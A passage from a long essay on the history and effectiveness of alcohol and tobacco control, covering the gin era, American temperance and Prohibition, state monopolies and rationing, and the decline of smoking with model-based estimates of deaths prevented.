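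Consumption fell by 31 percent within a year, and by 1757 the gin boom was over. But Sky History attributes part of the decline to a series of bad harvests, which made grain so expensive that landowners no longer needed to sell to distilleries. The bad harvests also raised food prices while wages fell, leaving the poor with less to spend on gin. Beer was also getting cheaper. The government then temporarily banned distilling from domestic grain, which may partly explain the very low figure for 1760.

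Warner and colleagues tried to separate these influences in a statistical analysis of spirits consumption from 1700 to 1771 that accounted for real wages and taxes. They found that each of the three major acts reduced consumption only briefly before it rose again, including the 1751 act, which in their view "succeeded by accident rather than by design". This is possible even given the consumption figures for 1751, 1752 and 1760, because consumption could have risen and fallen again between those years. The licensing rules plausibly account for part of the first year's fall, and expensive grain for much of the rest. Warner and colleagues also found that consumption fell for good only after large numbers of people had experienced the worst effects of spirits, which fits Graham's idea that societies learn from early victims.

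Whatever Londoners had learned about gin did not stop them from drinking more when it became cheaper. In 1825 Parliament cut the duty on spirits in England by nearly 40 percent to discourage smuggling. Spirit drinking rose sharply, and gin shops grew into large, showy "gin palaces". Some of the apparent increase in drinking may have come from people legally buying gin they would previously have bought from smugglers. By 1840 Londoners were drinking as much gin in total as in 1743, but the city had grown so much that the amount per person was well below the old peak.

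### How cheap spirits broke the tavern

The American colonies began with a system for controlling drinking that more or less worked. Aaron and Musto (1981), in a history written for the US National Research Council, describe colonists who drank at breakfast, at work and at supper, and who considered spirits a healthy food. Laws limited tavern hours and how much a customer could drink, and required taverns to offer food and lodging. Innkeepers mattered more than these laws. Local authorities licensed men of high standing, who were supposed to watch their customers and whom the customers generally obeyed. Their status was high enough that Harvard, which listed its students by social rank, put an innkeeper's son before a clergyman's.

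This depended on spirits being fairly scarce. Around 1700, New England began distilling large quantities of rum from West Indian molasses, and the price fell by almost half in 16 years. Illegal sellers multiplied. Boston's officials couldn't stop them, so they licensed many of them. The number of licenses rose from 72 in 1702 to 155 in 1732. By the middle of the century, innkeeping was an ordinary business and the innkeeper's son had lost his place on the Harvard list.

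Whiskey made spirits cheaper still. Western farmers had no roads for sending grain to market, and a packhorse could carry only four bushels of grain, but the whiskey made from 24. Congress repealed the whiskey tax in 1802. Within a few years of 1820, the wholesale price of rye whiskey fell from 60 cents a gallon to 30. By the most conservative estimate, annual consumption of spirits per person roughly doubled between the early 1790s and 1810, from 2.5 gallons to almost 5. People increasingly drank spirits in grogshops that served nothing else.

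### Pledges, lodges and the first dry states

Benjamin Rush, a physician who had signed the Declaration of Independence, published a tract against spirits in 1785. He argued that spirits, which nearly everyone believed were strengthening, poisoned people and gradually destroyed their self-control. He saw drunkards as victims of an addictive substance who could be cured only by complete abstinence from spirits. Rush also wanted fewer grogshops and more social stigma for those who sold or drank spirits, but he had no objection to beer or wine. Reformers distributed 200,000 copies of the tract in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

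Farmers in New York State who had read Rush founded a temperance society in 1808, but the movement grew slowly until clergymen set up a national one, the American Society of Temperance, in 1826. Its members pledged to give up spirits. Within three years 100,000 people had signed, and by 1835 1.5 million had, in a country of 13 million. In 1837 New York City's local society claimed 88,076 members in a city of 290,000. Temperance societies had every reason to overstate their membership, but even so, hosts in many towns could no longer assume that guests expected whiskey.

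In 1836 the movement's national convention voted to condemn all alcohol, including the beer and wine that Rush had tolerated. Membership in New York State was 220,000 in 1837 and fell by 100,000 in three years.

Mutual-aid lodges offered more practical help than a pledge did. The Washingtonians were former drunkards who recruited other drunkards. The Sons of Temperance, with 230,000 members in 1850, provided insurance, outings and ceremonies, and similar groups enrolled wives and children. A man whose friends all drank in the grogshop had lost their company if he gave up spirits. A lodge gave him new friends who expected him to stay sober, which is probably why these groups attracted skilled workers who had little interest in sermons. The urban poor, many of them immigrants, mostly stayed away.

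From the late 1830s reformers also turned to the law. Massachusetts banned the sale of spirits in amounts under 15 gallons, which stopped workers from buying a glass but let the rich buy in bulk, and people openly ignored the law. Maine banned sales altogether in 1851, so sellers charged a high price for a pickle and gave away a drink with it. Thirteen states prohibited spirits between 1851 and 1855, but only five of them were still dry by 1863.

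Consumption of whiskey and rum fell by at least half between 1820 and 1850. The state bans can't have caused this, because the first of the 13 came in 1851. The pledges and lodges are more plausible causes, and perhaps so are some earlier local restrictions. Aaron and Musto conclude that temperance campaigning probably sped up a change in drinking styles that also had other causes. Nobody can say by how much, because there was no similar country without a temperance movement to compare.

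Americans also shifted from spirits to beer. German-style lager arrived around 1840, and beer drinking rose sharply after 1850 as brewers supplied new immigrants. By the end of the century Americans got more of their alcohol from beer than from spirits, while total alcohol per person had hardly changed in fifty years. Rush might have called the move to a weaker drink a success, but the reformers who had condemned beer in 1836 did not.

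### The national ban

Their successors concentrated on the saloon. Brewers owned or controlled nearly 80 percent of saloons, usually by lending the keeper money for his license and stock. The keeper had to sell as much as he could to survive. At a dealers' convention in Ohio in 1874, one delegate recommended giving boys free drinks, because nickels spent on them would "return dollars to your tills" once the appetite had formed. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the movement from about 1905, supported any politician who voted its way, even if he drank. The number of dry states rose from three in 1906 to 23 in 1916, and voters had directly approved the ban in 17 of the 23.

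Despite the campaigns, Americans drank almost a third more pure alcohol per person in 1913 than in 1900. Many dry states allowed people to order liquor by mail from wet ones, and many voters wanted to close saloons without changing their own drinking.

National Prohibition took effect in January 1920. The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution banned making, selling and transporting intoxicating liquor, but not buying or drinking it. Congress defined "intoxicating" only after the states had ratified the amendment. The Volstead Act set the threshold at 0.5 percent alcohol, which astonished the brewers, who had expected to go on selling beer of moderate strength. Congress initially provided little more than $2 million and 1,500 agents to enforce the ban nationwide.

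The law also had gaps. Bootleggers set up fake perfume companies to obtain industrial alcohol. Grape growers sold bricks of concentrate with a warning that the dissolved juice would turn into wine if left in a cupboard for twenty days, which effectively told buyers how to make it.

### How much less did people drink?

Illegal sellers kept no public accounts, so researchers have had to infer consumption from deaths, hospital admissions and arrests. The estimates that Aaron and Musto consider credible show consumption falling by between a third and a half. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* found that it dropped at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. Dills, Jacobson and Miron's *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* found a similar pattern in city arrests for drunkenness, with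 a substantial short-run effect but little long-run effect.

Higher prices explain much of the fall. In 1928 a quart of beer cost six times as much as it had 12 years earlier, gin five times and whiskey four times. At Roodman's rule-of-thumb elasticity of −0.5, a quadrupling of the price would by itself halve purchases, although general inflation accounts for some of the price increase. Working-class families, who could least afford these prices, seem to have cut down most, perhaps by half.

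The best-known evidence is the death rate from cirrhosis, which fell among American men from 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929, a drop of 64 percent. But that period starts nine years before the national ban. Dills and Miron point out in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2003) that the death rate for the whole population began to decline slowly in 1908 and quickly around 1916. It had almost reached its 1920 level by 1919, and it stopped falling in 1920, when the ban began.

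Dills and Miron found that state bans contributed little to the earlier decline. Thirty-one states had passed bans by 1918, but these were mostly rural states whose laws had many exceptions, and more than half of Americans still lived in wet states. Dills and Miron also compared death rates across states and years, adjusted for other influences such as the age of the population, and estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent, much less than the 50 percent earlier writers had claimed. The estimate is uncertain because the ban began everywhere on the same day, which left no wet states for comparison.

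This analysis may also understate the effect of restrictions on alcohol, because some came before the ban. During the First World War the federal government stopped distillers from using grain and raised alcohol taxes, and Dills and Miron accept that these measures may have contributed to the steep fall in deaths before 1920. If so, partial restrictions had already achieved most of the reduction when the full ban added to it.

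### Was it a success?

In Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of his 2006 article, the historian Jack Blocker argues that Prohibition was partly successful as a public health measure and taught many people to drink little or nothing. He points out that the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later, and that the old saloon disappeared for good. Just after repeal, when tax records again made good estimates possible, Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol a year per person, compared with 2.6 gallons before the ban. The low figure after repeal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the Great Depression, when few people had money for drink.

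The economist Mark Thornton, in an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the ban "a miserable failure on all counts". He cites an estimate that purchases of alcohol fell by only about 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30, and argues that drinking was still rising when repeal came. He also argues that the ban led Americans back to spirits, which they had been giving up for decades. A smuggler's largest cost is avoiding detection, and a truckload of whiskey contains far more alcohol than a truckload of beer. Illegal sellers therefore favored spirits, whose price rose much less than that of beer. Blocker agrees that spirits made a dramatic comeback, but says that the volume consumed stayed below the level before the ban, while Thornton says it rose above that level.

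Sources also disagree about deaths from poisoned liquor. Thornton cites 4,154 in 1925, up from 1,064 in 1920. Aaron and Musto, using census figures for wood and denatured alcohol, put the peak at 369 in 1920 and say the rate hardly changed afterwards. These sources must be counting different things. Thornton also reports that the homicide rate in large cities rose from 5.6 per 100,000 in the first decade of the century to 8.4 in the second and 10 in the 1920s. Most of that increase came before the national ban, but he blames part of it on earlier drug and alcohol laws, and the national rate fell after repeal. The evidence on imprisonment is clearer. The number of federal convicts grew from about 4,000 before 1914 to 26,589 in 1932, largely because of Prohibition and other drug laws.

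University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Prohibition may have extended life for those born in dry counties* (2023) describes research suggesting that people born where alcohol was banned lived longer, perhaps because their mothers drank less during pregnancy.

Whether Prohibition succeeded depends partly on what people expected of it. Levine and Reinarman, in *From Prohibition to Regulation*, object to treating it as a public health campaign at all, because its supporters had promised that it would solve the country's main social and economic problems. It obviously did not. It did reduce drinking, especially at first, but the extra reduction over wartime controls was probably modest and came with an illegal industry far larger than any those controls had created.

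### Why voters changed their minds

Americans had seen Prohibition's failures by 1928, but that year they still elected Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban, and a Congress in which 80 of 96 senators did too. The failures alone therefore don't explain why Prohibition was later repealed. Blocker thinks weak enforcement may even have helped the law survive, since people could vote to deny alcohol to others while still getting it themselves.

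The Depression helped the campaign for repeal. The federal government had collected $365 million in taxes on spirits in 1919 and less than $13 million in 1929. With millions out of work, campaigners shifted their main argument from liberty to jobs and tax revenue. Prohibitionists had spent years crediting their law with the prosperity of the 1920s, which made it hard for them to reply. Franklin Roosevelt promised repeal in 1932. In the state votes that followed, about 15 million people supported repeal and 4 million opposed it, and the ban ended in December 1933.

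Graham's rule that customs must change before laws can does not quite fit this history. Prohibition followed a century of temperance campaigning, so it hardly came before customs had changed. But much of that change was disapproval of saloons and of other people's drinking, and the law went further. Blocker suggests that a milder law, allowing beer and light wine, might have met the economic objections in 1933 and kept controls on spirits.

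### Selling alcohol without promoting it

Several governments tried policies between a free market and a ban. They let people buy alcohol but removed the seller's profit motive or limited what each person could buy.

South Carolina tried the idea early, in 1893. The state closed its 613 licensed saloons and replaced them with 146 public dispensaries, where customers could buy only during limited hours and with a signed request. Profits soon reached half a million dollars a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Then officials began taking bribes from distillers, and dispensaries stopped requiring the written requests. The state abolished the system in 1907, and prohibitionists concluded that half measures didn't work.

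Carlisle, in the north of England, did better. By 1916 wartime industrial growth had doubled the adult male population, and drunkenness had soared. A government board bought every alcohol business in an area of 500 square miles. It cut the number of licensed premises from 203 to 69, closed them on Sundays, stopped selling beer mixed with spirits and opened taverns that served decent meals. Its salaried managers had no reason to push drink, so they resembled the old colonial innkeeper more than the indebted saloonkeeper. Aaron and Musto report that drunkenness declined rapidly and that all parts of the community came to support the scheme. However, they give no figures for the decline, and Britain was restricting alcohol nationally at the same time, so the board's contribution is unclear.

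Sweden rationed spirits individually under a system designed by the physician Ivan Bratt, which spread from Stockholm to the rest of the country during the 1910s. Each approved adult had a book that recorded purchases of spirits and set a monthly limit. Officials could reduce or refuse the ration of anyone whose drinking caused problems. Swedish voters narrowly rejected full prohibition in 1922, so rationing remained the main alternative. The system was intrusive and unequal, since officials gave larger rations to men of higher standing and usually none to married women. After Sweden abolished the books in 1955, sales of spirits and arrests for drunkenness jumped, and the government raised taxes to bring them down again. The jump suggests that rationing had restrained many people's drinking. This is stronger evidence than the Carlisle case because the change came in peacetime.

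After the repeal of Prohibition, 15 American states set up liquor monopolies between 1933 and 1935. The monopolies were meant to keep order in the trade, but the states were broke and had to buy their first stock on credit from the distillers. The states soon cared more about revenue than restraint, and some encouraged sales. Public ownership removes the private seller's motive to sell more, but a state that needs money can easily acquire that motive itself.

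Scotland's minimum price per unit of alcohol is a recent version of the middle way. It leaves private shops in business but stops them from selling strong drink very cheaply. Evaluators credited the policy with reducing deaths compared with an estimate of what would have happened without it, based largely on trends in England. The actual number of deaths rose during the pandemic, as it did in England, so Scots who look only at the yearly totals could reasonably think the policy had failed. The Scottish government disagreed and raised the minimum from 50 to 65 pence in September 2024.

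### Drinking since repeal

Americans returned slowly to their old level of drinking after Prohibition. Consumption was around 1.5 gallons of pure alcohol per person a year during the Depression, about 2 gallons in the 1950s and 2.4 gallons in the 1960s. It did not pass its pre-Prohibition peak until the early 1970s. Dufour (1995), in *Twenty-Five Years of Alcohol Epidemiology*, puts the later peak at just under 2.8 gallons in 1980 and 1981, nearly half a century after repeal.

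Blocker takes the slow recovery as a sign that Prohibition had changed people's habits. In 1939, 42 percent of Americans told pollsters that they did not drink, and in 1960 the share was still 38 percent. Poverty can't explain the 1960 figure. But the states had also replaced Prohibition with strict controls on licenses, hours and sales, which could have held drinking down even as attitudes softened. Alcoholics Anonymous, founded in 1935, taught that some people could not drink safely, which Blocker thinks reassured everyone else that they could. Distillers and brewers, afraid that the ban might return, advertised drinking as an elegant thing to do at home.

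Consumption fell by 12 percent between 1981 and the end of the decade, and then to 2.31 gallons in 1991 and 1992. It was still about 2.3 gallons around 2020, according to a Boston University *POV* article written for the centenary of Prohibition.

The share of Americans who drink has since fallen. *Americans' Drinking Remains at Record Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that 54 percent of American adults told the polling company Gallup in July 2026 that they drink at least occasionally, the same as the year before and the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in 1939. *More Americans view alcohol as harmful to health, poll finds* (Boggs, 2026) reports that the same poll found growing concern about alcohol's effects on health. Experts quoted in *Americans Are (Still) Drinking Less than Ever Before* (Mosbergen, 2026) think this growing awareness is a cause of the decline.

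Information and custom are more plausible explanations for the decline Gallup reports than for those after 1751 and 1920, because no major new law against drinking came before it. But the share of people who drink doesn't show how much the remaining drinkers consume. Gallup also relies on people to report their own habits, and some may be less willing to admit to drinking as it becomes less respectable.

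## What brought smoking down?

Allies of the American temperance movement also campaigned against cigarettes. In the first two decades of the twentieth century, 15 states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes, according to *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), a history and review of the evidence from the CDC, the US public health agency. The reformers worried about morals more than health, and thought cigarettes led young people to alcohol and narcotics. The states had repealed all these bans by 1927, and smoking rose in most years until the early 1960s.

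Smoking then declined for six decades without a ban. ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) puts the share of American adults who smoked at 42 percent in the mid-1960s and 9 percent in 2025. Scientists, doctors, campaigners, courts and governments all contributed, often in the same years, so it is hard to say how much each achieved.

### Cheap cigarettes and the first evidence

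In the 1880s the manufacturer James B. Duke began using a machine that rolled about 200 cigarettes a minute, many times more than a skilled worker could. Cigarettes became cheap, and Duke's American Tobacco Company and its later rivals advertised them nationwide. Consumption peaked in the early 1960s at about 4,400 cigarettes a year, or 12 a day, for every adult, including nonsmokers. Some advertisements made health claims. Old Gold promised "not a cough in a carload", and the makers of Kool offered throat specialists menthol cigarettes to give to patients with colds.

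Lung cancer was so rare in 1910 that the surgeon Alton Ochsner, then a medical student, was invited to an autopsy just to see a case. A few decades later he was treating many such patients. Some doctors thought the disease only seemed more common because diagnosis had improved, and others blamed road tar or car exhaust.

In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain published large case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned patients in London hospitals. Only 2 of their 649 men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other diseases. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times higher among the men with cancer, even though nearly everyone in both groups smoked. Sick people may misremember their habits, so researchers also followed healthy people to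 see who died. In 1954 the American Cancer Society announced that, among 180,000 older men, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of nonsmokers.

News that cigarettes might cause lung cancer had little lasting effect on smoking. Consumption dipped in 1953 and 1954, then rose sharply. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83 percent of Americans had heard this claim, but only 41 percent believed it. By then, the tobacco companies had begun a long campaign to make the science look unsettled.

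### From the 1964 report to smoke-free laws

In 1962 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, set up a committee to review the evidence on smoking. He excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the subject and let interested organizations, including the tobacco industry's institute, reject candidates. In January 1964 the committee's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Earlier reviews had reached the same conclusion, but the tobacco industry could not easily call this committee biased because the industry had helped to vet its members. The Surgeon General released the report on a Saturday, partly to get it into the Sunday newspapers.

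Even so, in a 1966 poll only 40 percent of Americans called smoking a major cause of lung cancer. In 1965 Congress had required each pack to carry a warning, but only that smoking "may be hazardous". The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission for four years from restricting cigarette advertising.

A stronger measure came in 1967, when a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the federal broadcasting regulator that stations carrying cigarette commercials also had to broadcast the case against smoking. The three big networks broadcast 1,300 antismoking messages in 1968, at no charge to the campaigners. Annual consumption fell from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970, a drop of about 5 percent. Congress then banned cigarette commercials from radio and television in 1971. Stations no longer had to carry the antismoking messages, and consumption rose again for a while. In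 the short run, the ban may have helped the industry by ending messages that were driving customers away.

During the 1970s, campaigners began to speak for nonsmokers. Groups such as Californians for Nonsmokers' Rights borrowed the language of the civil rights and environmental movements and demanded clean air indoors. In 1973 federal regulators ordered airlines to seat smokers separately, and Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in some public places. Connecticut restricted it in restaurants the next year. Evidence that other people's smoke causes lung cancer appeared only in 1981, and the Surgeon General endorsed that conclusion in 1986. The number of communities with laws against smoking in public nearly quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300. By 1990 Congress had in effect banned smoking on all domestic flights.

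California combined several of these methods. In 1988 its voters raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and reserved part of the revenue for anti-smoking advertising and local programs. Tobacco in Australia's *Quantifying the role of tobacco control in averting disease and early death* cites an estimate that the program prevented 33,300 deaths from heart disease between 1989 and 1997. The risk of heart disease falls much sooner after people quit than the risk of lung cancer does, so a program could show results within a decade. Other states soon copied California.

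The 1998 settlement between the states and the cigarette companies limited marketing and paid for a national antismoking campaign. The companies immediately raised their prices to cover the cost, so the settlement also worked like a tax. Meanwhile, smoke-free laws spread from sections of restaurants to whole buildings. By January 2015, 65 percent of Americans lived in places that banned smoking at work, and 49 percent lived in places that also banned it in restaurants and bars (Farrelly, Chaloupka and colleagues, 2017, *Taking Stock of Tobacco Control Program and Policy Science and Impact*).

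### How many deaths did all this prevent?

Smoking fell after 1964, but it might have fallen anyway. To measure the effect of tobacco control, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The best-known attempt is *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (Holford, Meza and colleagues, 2014).

They used national health surveys, which asked people when they had started and stopped smoking, to reconstruct the smoking histories of people born in each year since 1864. From these histories they calculated how likely a nonsmoker was to start, and a smoker to quit, at each age. They also had to correct for smokers who had died too early to appear in the surveys.

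As Holford (2024) explains in *Cigarette smoking focus*, the researchers built a counterfactual in which each new generation of Americans took up smoking as readily, and quit as slowly, as people did before 1964. They then applied the death rates of current smokers, former smokers and people who never smoked to both the real and the imaginary population. If six men in ten would have smoked at the old rates but only four did, they gave the other two the lower death rate of men who never smoked.

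Smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and another 8.0 million would have died prematurely if the old rates had continued. Tobacco control therefore prevented about 31 percent of the 25.7 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred. People who avoided such a death gained an average of 19.6 years of life.

The benefit grew slowly. University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* reports that the share of deaths avoided rose from 11 percent in the first decade to 48 percent between 2004 and 2012. Smoking usually kills people in middle or old age, so a 16-year-old who decided not to start in 1970 avoided a risk that would have come mostly after 2000.

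Holford and colleagues put the number of deaths avoided at 7.4 to 8.3 million, a narrow range for an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They varied the counterfactual within limits they found plausible, and a skeptic could choose wider ones. Doctors and some other well-informed people were already quitting in the 1950s, so some of the later decline might have happened without a report or any laws. But more and more women had been taking up smoking, and without the response to smoking, their rates might have kept rising above the 1964 level.

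The estimate also depends on what counts as tobacco control. In The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014), Kenneth Warner, who co-wrote the study, defines it as all private, voluntary and public efforts to reduce the toll of smoking. That includes charity leaflets and doctors' advice as well as taxes. The 8 million figure therefore covers society's whole response, both law and custom, and doesn't show how much legislation achieved by itself.

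The figure is probably too low. It leaves out deaths from secondhand smoke, and 2 Minute Medicine points out that it uses estimates of smokers' risk from 1999, which seem to understate the danger. Holford and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the gain in life expectancy at age 40 since 1964 to tobacco control. Using another model, van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012), in *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, attribute to it at most 14 percent of the total gain in life expectancy since 1960. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because tobacco control accounts for a smaller share of a total that includes lives saved in childhood. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that the estimate depends on the model.

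### Which policies did the most?

The SimSmoke computer model represents individual policies. In *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model*, Levy, Yuan and Li (2018) started it with the American population of 1993 and ran it forward several times. One run included all the new policies that federal and state governments had adopted by 2017. Another kept every policy as it was in 1993. The remaining runs changed one kind of policy at a time.

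In 1993, 25.6 percent of men smoked cigarettes without also using smokeless tobacco. The table shows the share for 2017 in each run.

| Policies that changed after 1993 | Men smoking in 2017 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.9% |
| Media campaigns only | 20.8% |
| Advertising limits only | 20.8% |
| Enforcement of age limits only | 20.5% |
| Help with quitting only | 20.2% |
| Smoke-free laws only | 20.0% |
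| Price only | 15.8% |
| All of them | 13.6% |

Smoking among men fell by 12 percentage points in the model run with all the policies. It would have fallen by 4.7 points without any new policy, because the model carries forward the 1993 rates of starting and quitting, which already reflected thirty years of warnings and changing customs. New policies account for the other 7.3 points, and higher prices alone would have achieved 5.1 of those. The results for women are very similar.

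However, the researchers set the size of each policy's effect in SimSmoke using earlier studies, so the model's results aren't independent evidence that price matters most. They assumed, for example, that a 10 percent price rise cuts the number of smokers by 4 percent among teenagers under 18 but by only 1 percent among people aged 35 to 64, and that a well-enforced ban on smoking in all workplaces cuts it by 6 percent. The model multiplies these effects by how much each policy changed. Prices rose a great deal after 1993, while national media campaigns grew only from a low level to a moderate one, so the small effect for media campaigns doesn't mean that a large campaign would achieve little.

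A comparison with real surveys gives the total some support. The model predicted that 14.2 percent of men would smoke in 2015, and the survey found 14.9 percent. But the match is close partly because errors canceled out. Among men aged 18 to 24, the model predicted a 19 percent decline between 1993 and 2002, while the survey showed a 5 percent increase. Between 2011 and 2015 it predicted almost no change in this group, but smoking fell by 17 percent. Levy and colleagues suggest that the spread of e-cigarettes, which the model ignored, may explain the rapid decline in those years.

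SimSmoke also doesn't represent social custom separately. According to a profile of the model published by CISNET, a cancer modeling network, influences other than policy enter only through past rates of starting and quitting. If smoking became less respectable after 1993 for reasons unrelated to policy, the model would either miss the resulting decline or attribute it to taxes and laws, if the studies behind its assumptions had done so.

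Price was probably the strongest single policy after 1993. This agrees with the separate evidence on price elasticity, and it is plausible because a tax reaches every smoker at every purchase. We can conclude much less about the decades before 1993, when the 1964 report, the free television messages and the first smoke-free laws appeared.

The model also shows how late the health benefits arrive. By 2017, the policies adopted since 1993 had prevented about 436,000 deaths. Levy and colleagues project that the total will reach 7.5 million by 2067, even if governments do nothing more.

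### Did custom lead law?

The decline of smoking among doctors is the best evidence for Paul Graham's view that customs had to change before laws could. According to the CDC report, 60 percent of American doctors smoked in 1949 and only 30 percent in 1964, before the first warning label. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008), a review of 57 surveys, found that the rate fell from around 40 percent in the 1960s to under 10 percent in the 1980s. The surveys defined smokers differently, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly, but both show that doctors quit well before their patients.

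Doctors who quit smoking did so because they read the medical journals and saw what happened to patients, not because a law made them. Some also quit because of their own symptoms. In a 1965 survey in Oregon, doctors who had quit before 1964 were more likely to give physical symptoms as their reason, while those who quit later were more likely to cite the scientific evidence.

Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because doctors in other countries could read the same research. Smith lists surveys in which 55 percent of Dutch doctors smoked in 1981 and 42 percent of Japanese doctors in 1983, compared with 8 percent of doctors in Rhode Island in 1983. American doctors seem to have developed a norm against smoking that doctors elsewhere had not. Once most of a doctor's colleagues have stopped, smoking at a medical conference looks careless or even hypocritical. The American Medical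 Association changed its position much more slowly than doctors changed their habits. In 1964 it still opposed warning labels, partly because it needed congressmen from tobacco-growing states to support it on other issues.

On smoke-free places, opinion among nonsmokers clearly came before the law and the research. In a national survey in 1970, 58 percent of men and 72 percent of women who had never smoked agreed that smoking should be allowed in fewer places. More than three-quarters of this group found it annoying to be near a smoker. Arizona passed its law restricting smoking in public places three years later, and researchers linked other people's smoke to lung cancer more than a decade after the survey.

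Despite their opinions, many of these people kept tolerating smoke from guests and strangers until laws gave them a rule to point to. By 1983, 82 percent of nonsmokers told Gallup that smokers should not smoke near them, and 64 percent of smokers agreed. Each local law also seems to have made the next one easier to pass, since nearby towns could see that restaurants still had customers.

Smoke-free laws generally did not apply to private homes, yet by 2014 most American households had banned smoking indoors, which suggests that people were doing more than obeying the law. Some households probably copied the rule they had become used to at work. Others may have learned that smoke harms children, in which case the laws and the household rules had a common cause. Historical evidence of this kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

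For smoking, the order was roughly evidence, private opinion, law and finally everyday custom, with each later step strengthening the ones before it. Legislators needed public support, as Graham says, but they did not need to wait until smoking had become disreputable. Taxes needed even less of a change in custom, because they required nothing of the people around the smoker. When Californians voted for their tax in 1988, fewer than three in ten American adults smoked, so most voters could support it without having to pay it. The state bans of the early twentieth century, by contrast, failed when smoking was becoming more popular every year and few people had any reason to think it deadly.

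### Who still smokes?

In 1964 smoking was common at every level of American society, but it has since become concentrated among people with less money and education. In the federal government's 2021 health survey, about 18 percent of adults with low incomes smoked, compared with 7 percent of those with high incomes. The gap by education was wider, with about 31 percent of people whose highest qualification was a GED (a high school equivalency certificate) smoking, compared with 3 percent of those with a graduate degree.

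Several of the defenses worked better for people who were well off. Farrelly and colleagues note that even states with strong smoke-free laws often exempt warehouses, hotels and small businesses. These workplaces tend to employ low-wage workers, who smoke more than average. An office worker in a smoke-free building has to go outside for each cigarette and has colleagues who have quit, while a worker in an exempt warehouse may have neither incentive to quit. Poorer smokers may also find it harder to get treatment, because some state Medicaid programs, which insure people on low incomes, cover only a few quitting aids or charge for them.

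Education does not automatically protect people. A 1950s survey found that better-educated nonsmokers were more likely than less-educated ones to accept that smoking harms health, but better-educated smokers were more skeptical of this than other smokers. People with a reason to doubt the evidence could use their education to argue against it. Educated groups may therefore have benefited less from understanding the first studies than from belonging to social circles where quitting later became normal.

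Where people live also makes a large difference. *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections* (Stone, Pierce and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of 1.8 million people between 1992 and 2022. Smoking fell significantly in every state, but in 2022 the rate still ranged from 4.4 percent in Utah to 16.4 percent in Maine, with California second lowest at 5.6 percent. Utah and California probably have low rates for different reasons. Utah's dominant church has long forbidden tobacco, and smoking was already rarest there in the 1990s, while California had an unusually early and well-funded government program to reduce smoking.

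States that started with similar rates have also diverged. Nevada's smoking rate fell from 26.0 percent in the 1990s to 7.7 percent in 2022, while Iowa's fell only from 22.9 to 15.8 percent. Estimates for a single small state are imprecise, so Stone and colleagues also divided the states into three groups by how much people smoked in the 1990s. The rate fell from 20.5 to 7.4 percent in the group with the least smoking and from 26.3 to 12.7 percent in the group with the most.

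The gap between the two groups narrowed slightly in percentage points, from 5.8 to 5.3, but widened in relative terms. People in the high-smoking states were 1.3 times as likely to smoke as people in the low-smoking states in the 1990s, and 1.7 times as likely in 2022. Stone and colleagues project rates of 6.6 and 3.8 percent for 2035 and describe the gap as closing, but at those rates people in the high-smoking states would still be 1.7 times as likely to smoke.

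In the high-smoking states, smoking among people aged 18 to 24 fell by 21 percentage points in about two decades, more than in the low-smoking states. But among people aged 50 and over, it fell only half as fast as in the low-smoking states. Most deaths from smoking occur in this older group, so the gap between states in smoking deaths will last much longer than the gap in smoking among the young.

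### The rest of the world

In 2003 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its first treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It took effect in 2005 and now has more than 180 parties, though the United States signed but never ratified it. The treaty commits governments to protect people from smoke in indoor public places, put large health warnings on packs and ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow. It also recommends higher taxes and requires governments to shield their health policies from the tobacco industry, but countries that ignore their duties under the treaty face no real penalty.

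The WHO estimated in October 2025 that 19.5 percent of the world's adults used tobacco in 2024, down from 26.2 percent in 2010. These figures include smokeless tobacco, so they are not directly comparable with the American figures for cigarettes. Because the population has grown, the number of users has fallen more slowly, from 1.38 billion in 2000 to about 1.2 billion. Roughly a third of men use tobacco, compared with about 7 percent of women.

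The treaty's contribution is uncertain. In a 2019 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that global cigarette consumption did not fall any faster after 2003. Relative to earlier trends, consumption fell in rich countries and rose in poorer and Asian ones. A treaty can help a health minister win an argument with a finance minister, but its effect depends on what each government then does.

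Brazil took extensive action against smoking, starting before there was a treaty. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* estimates that smoking there fell from 35.4 percent of adults in 1989 to 16.8 percent in 2010, and that it would have been 31.0 percent in 2010 without new policies. As in the United States, price had the largest effect. The model has the same weakness as the American version, because its policy effects are assumed. Assuming weaker effects puts smoking in 2010 at 22.2 percent, and assuming stronger ones puts it at 10.5 percent. Still, this was a large decline for a middle-income country in about twenty years.

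### Ending sales one birth year at a time

A few governments now want to end smoking with a generational sales ban, which makes it permanently illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born after a certain date. People who already smoke can keep buying cigarettes, but the group of legal customers gets older every year and eventually disappears.

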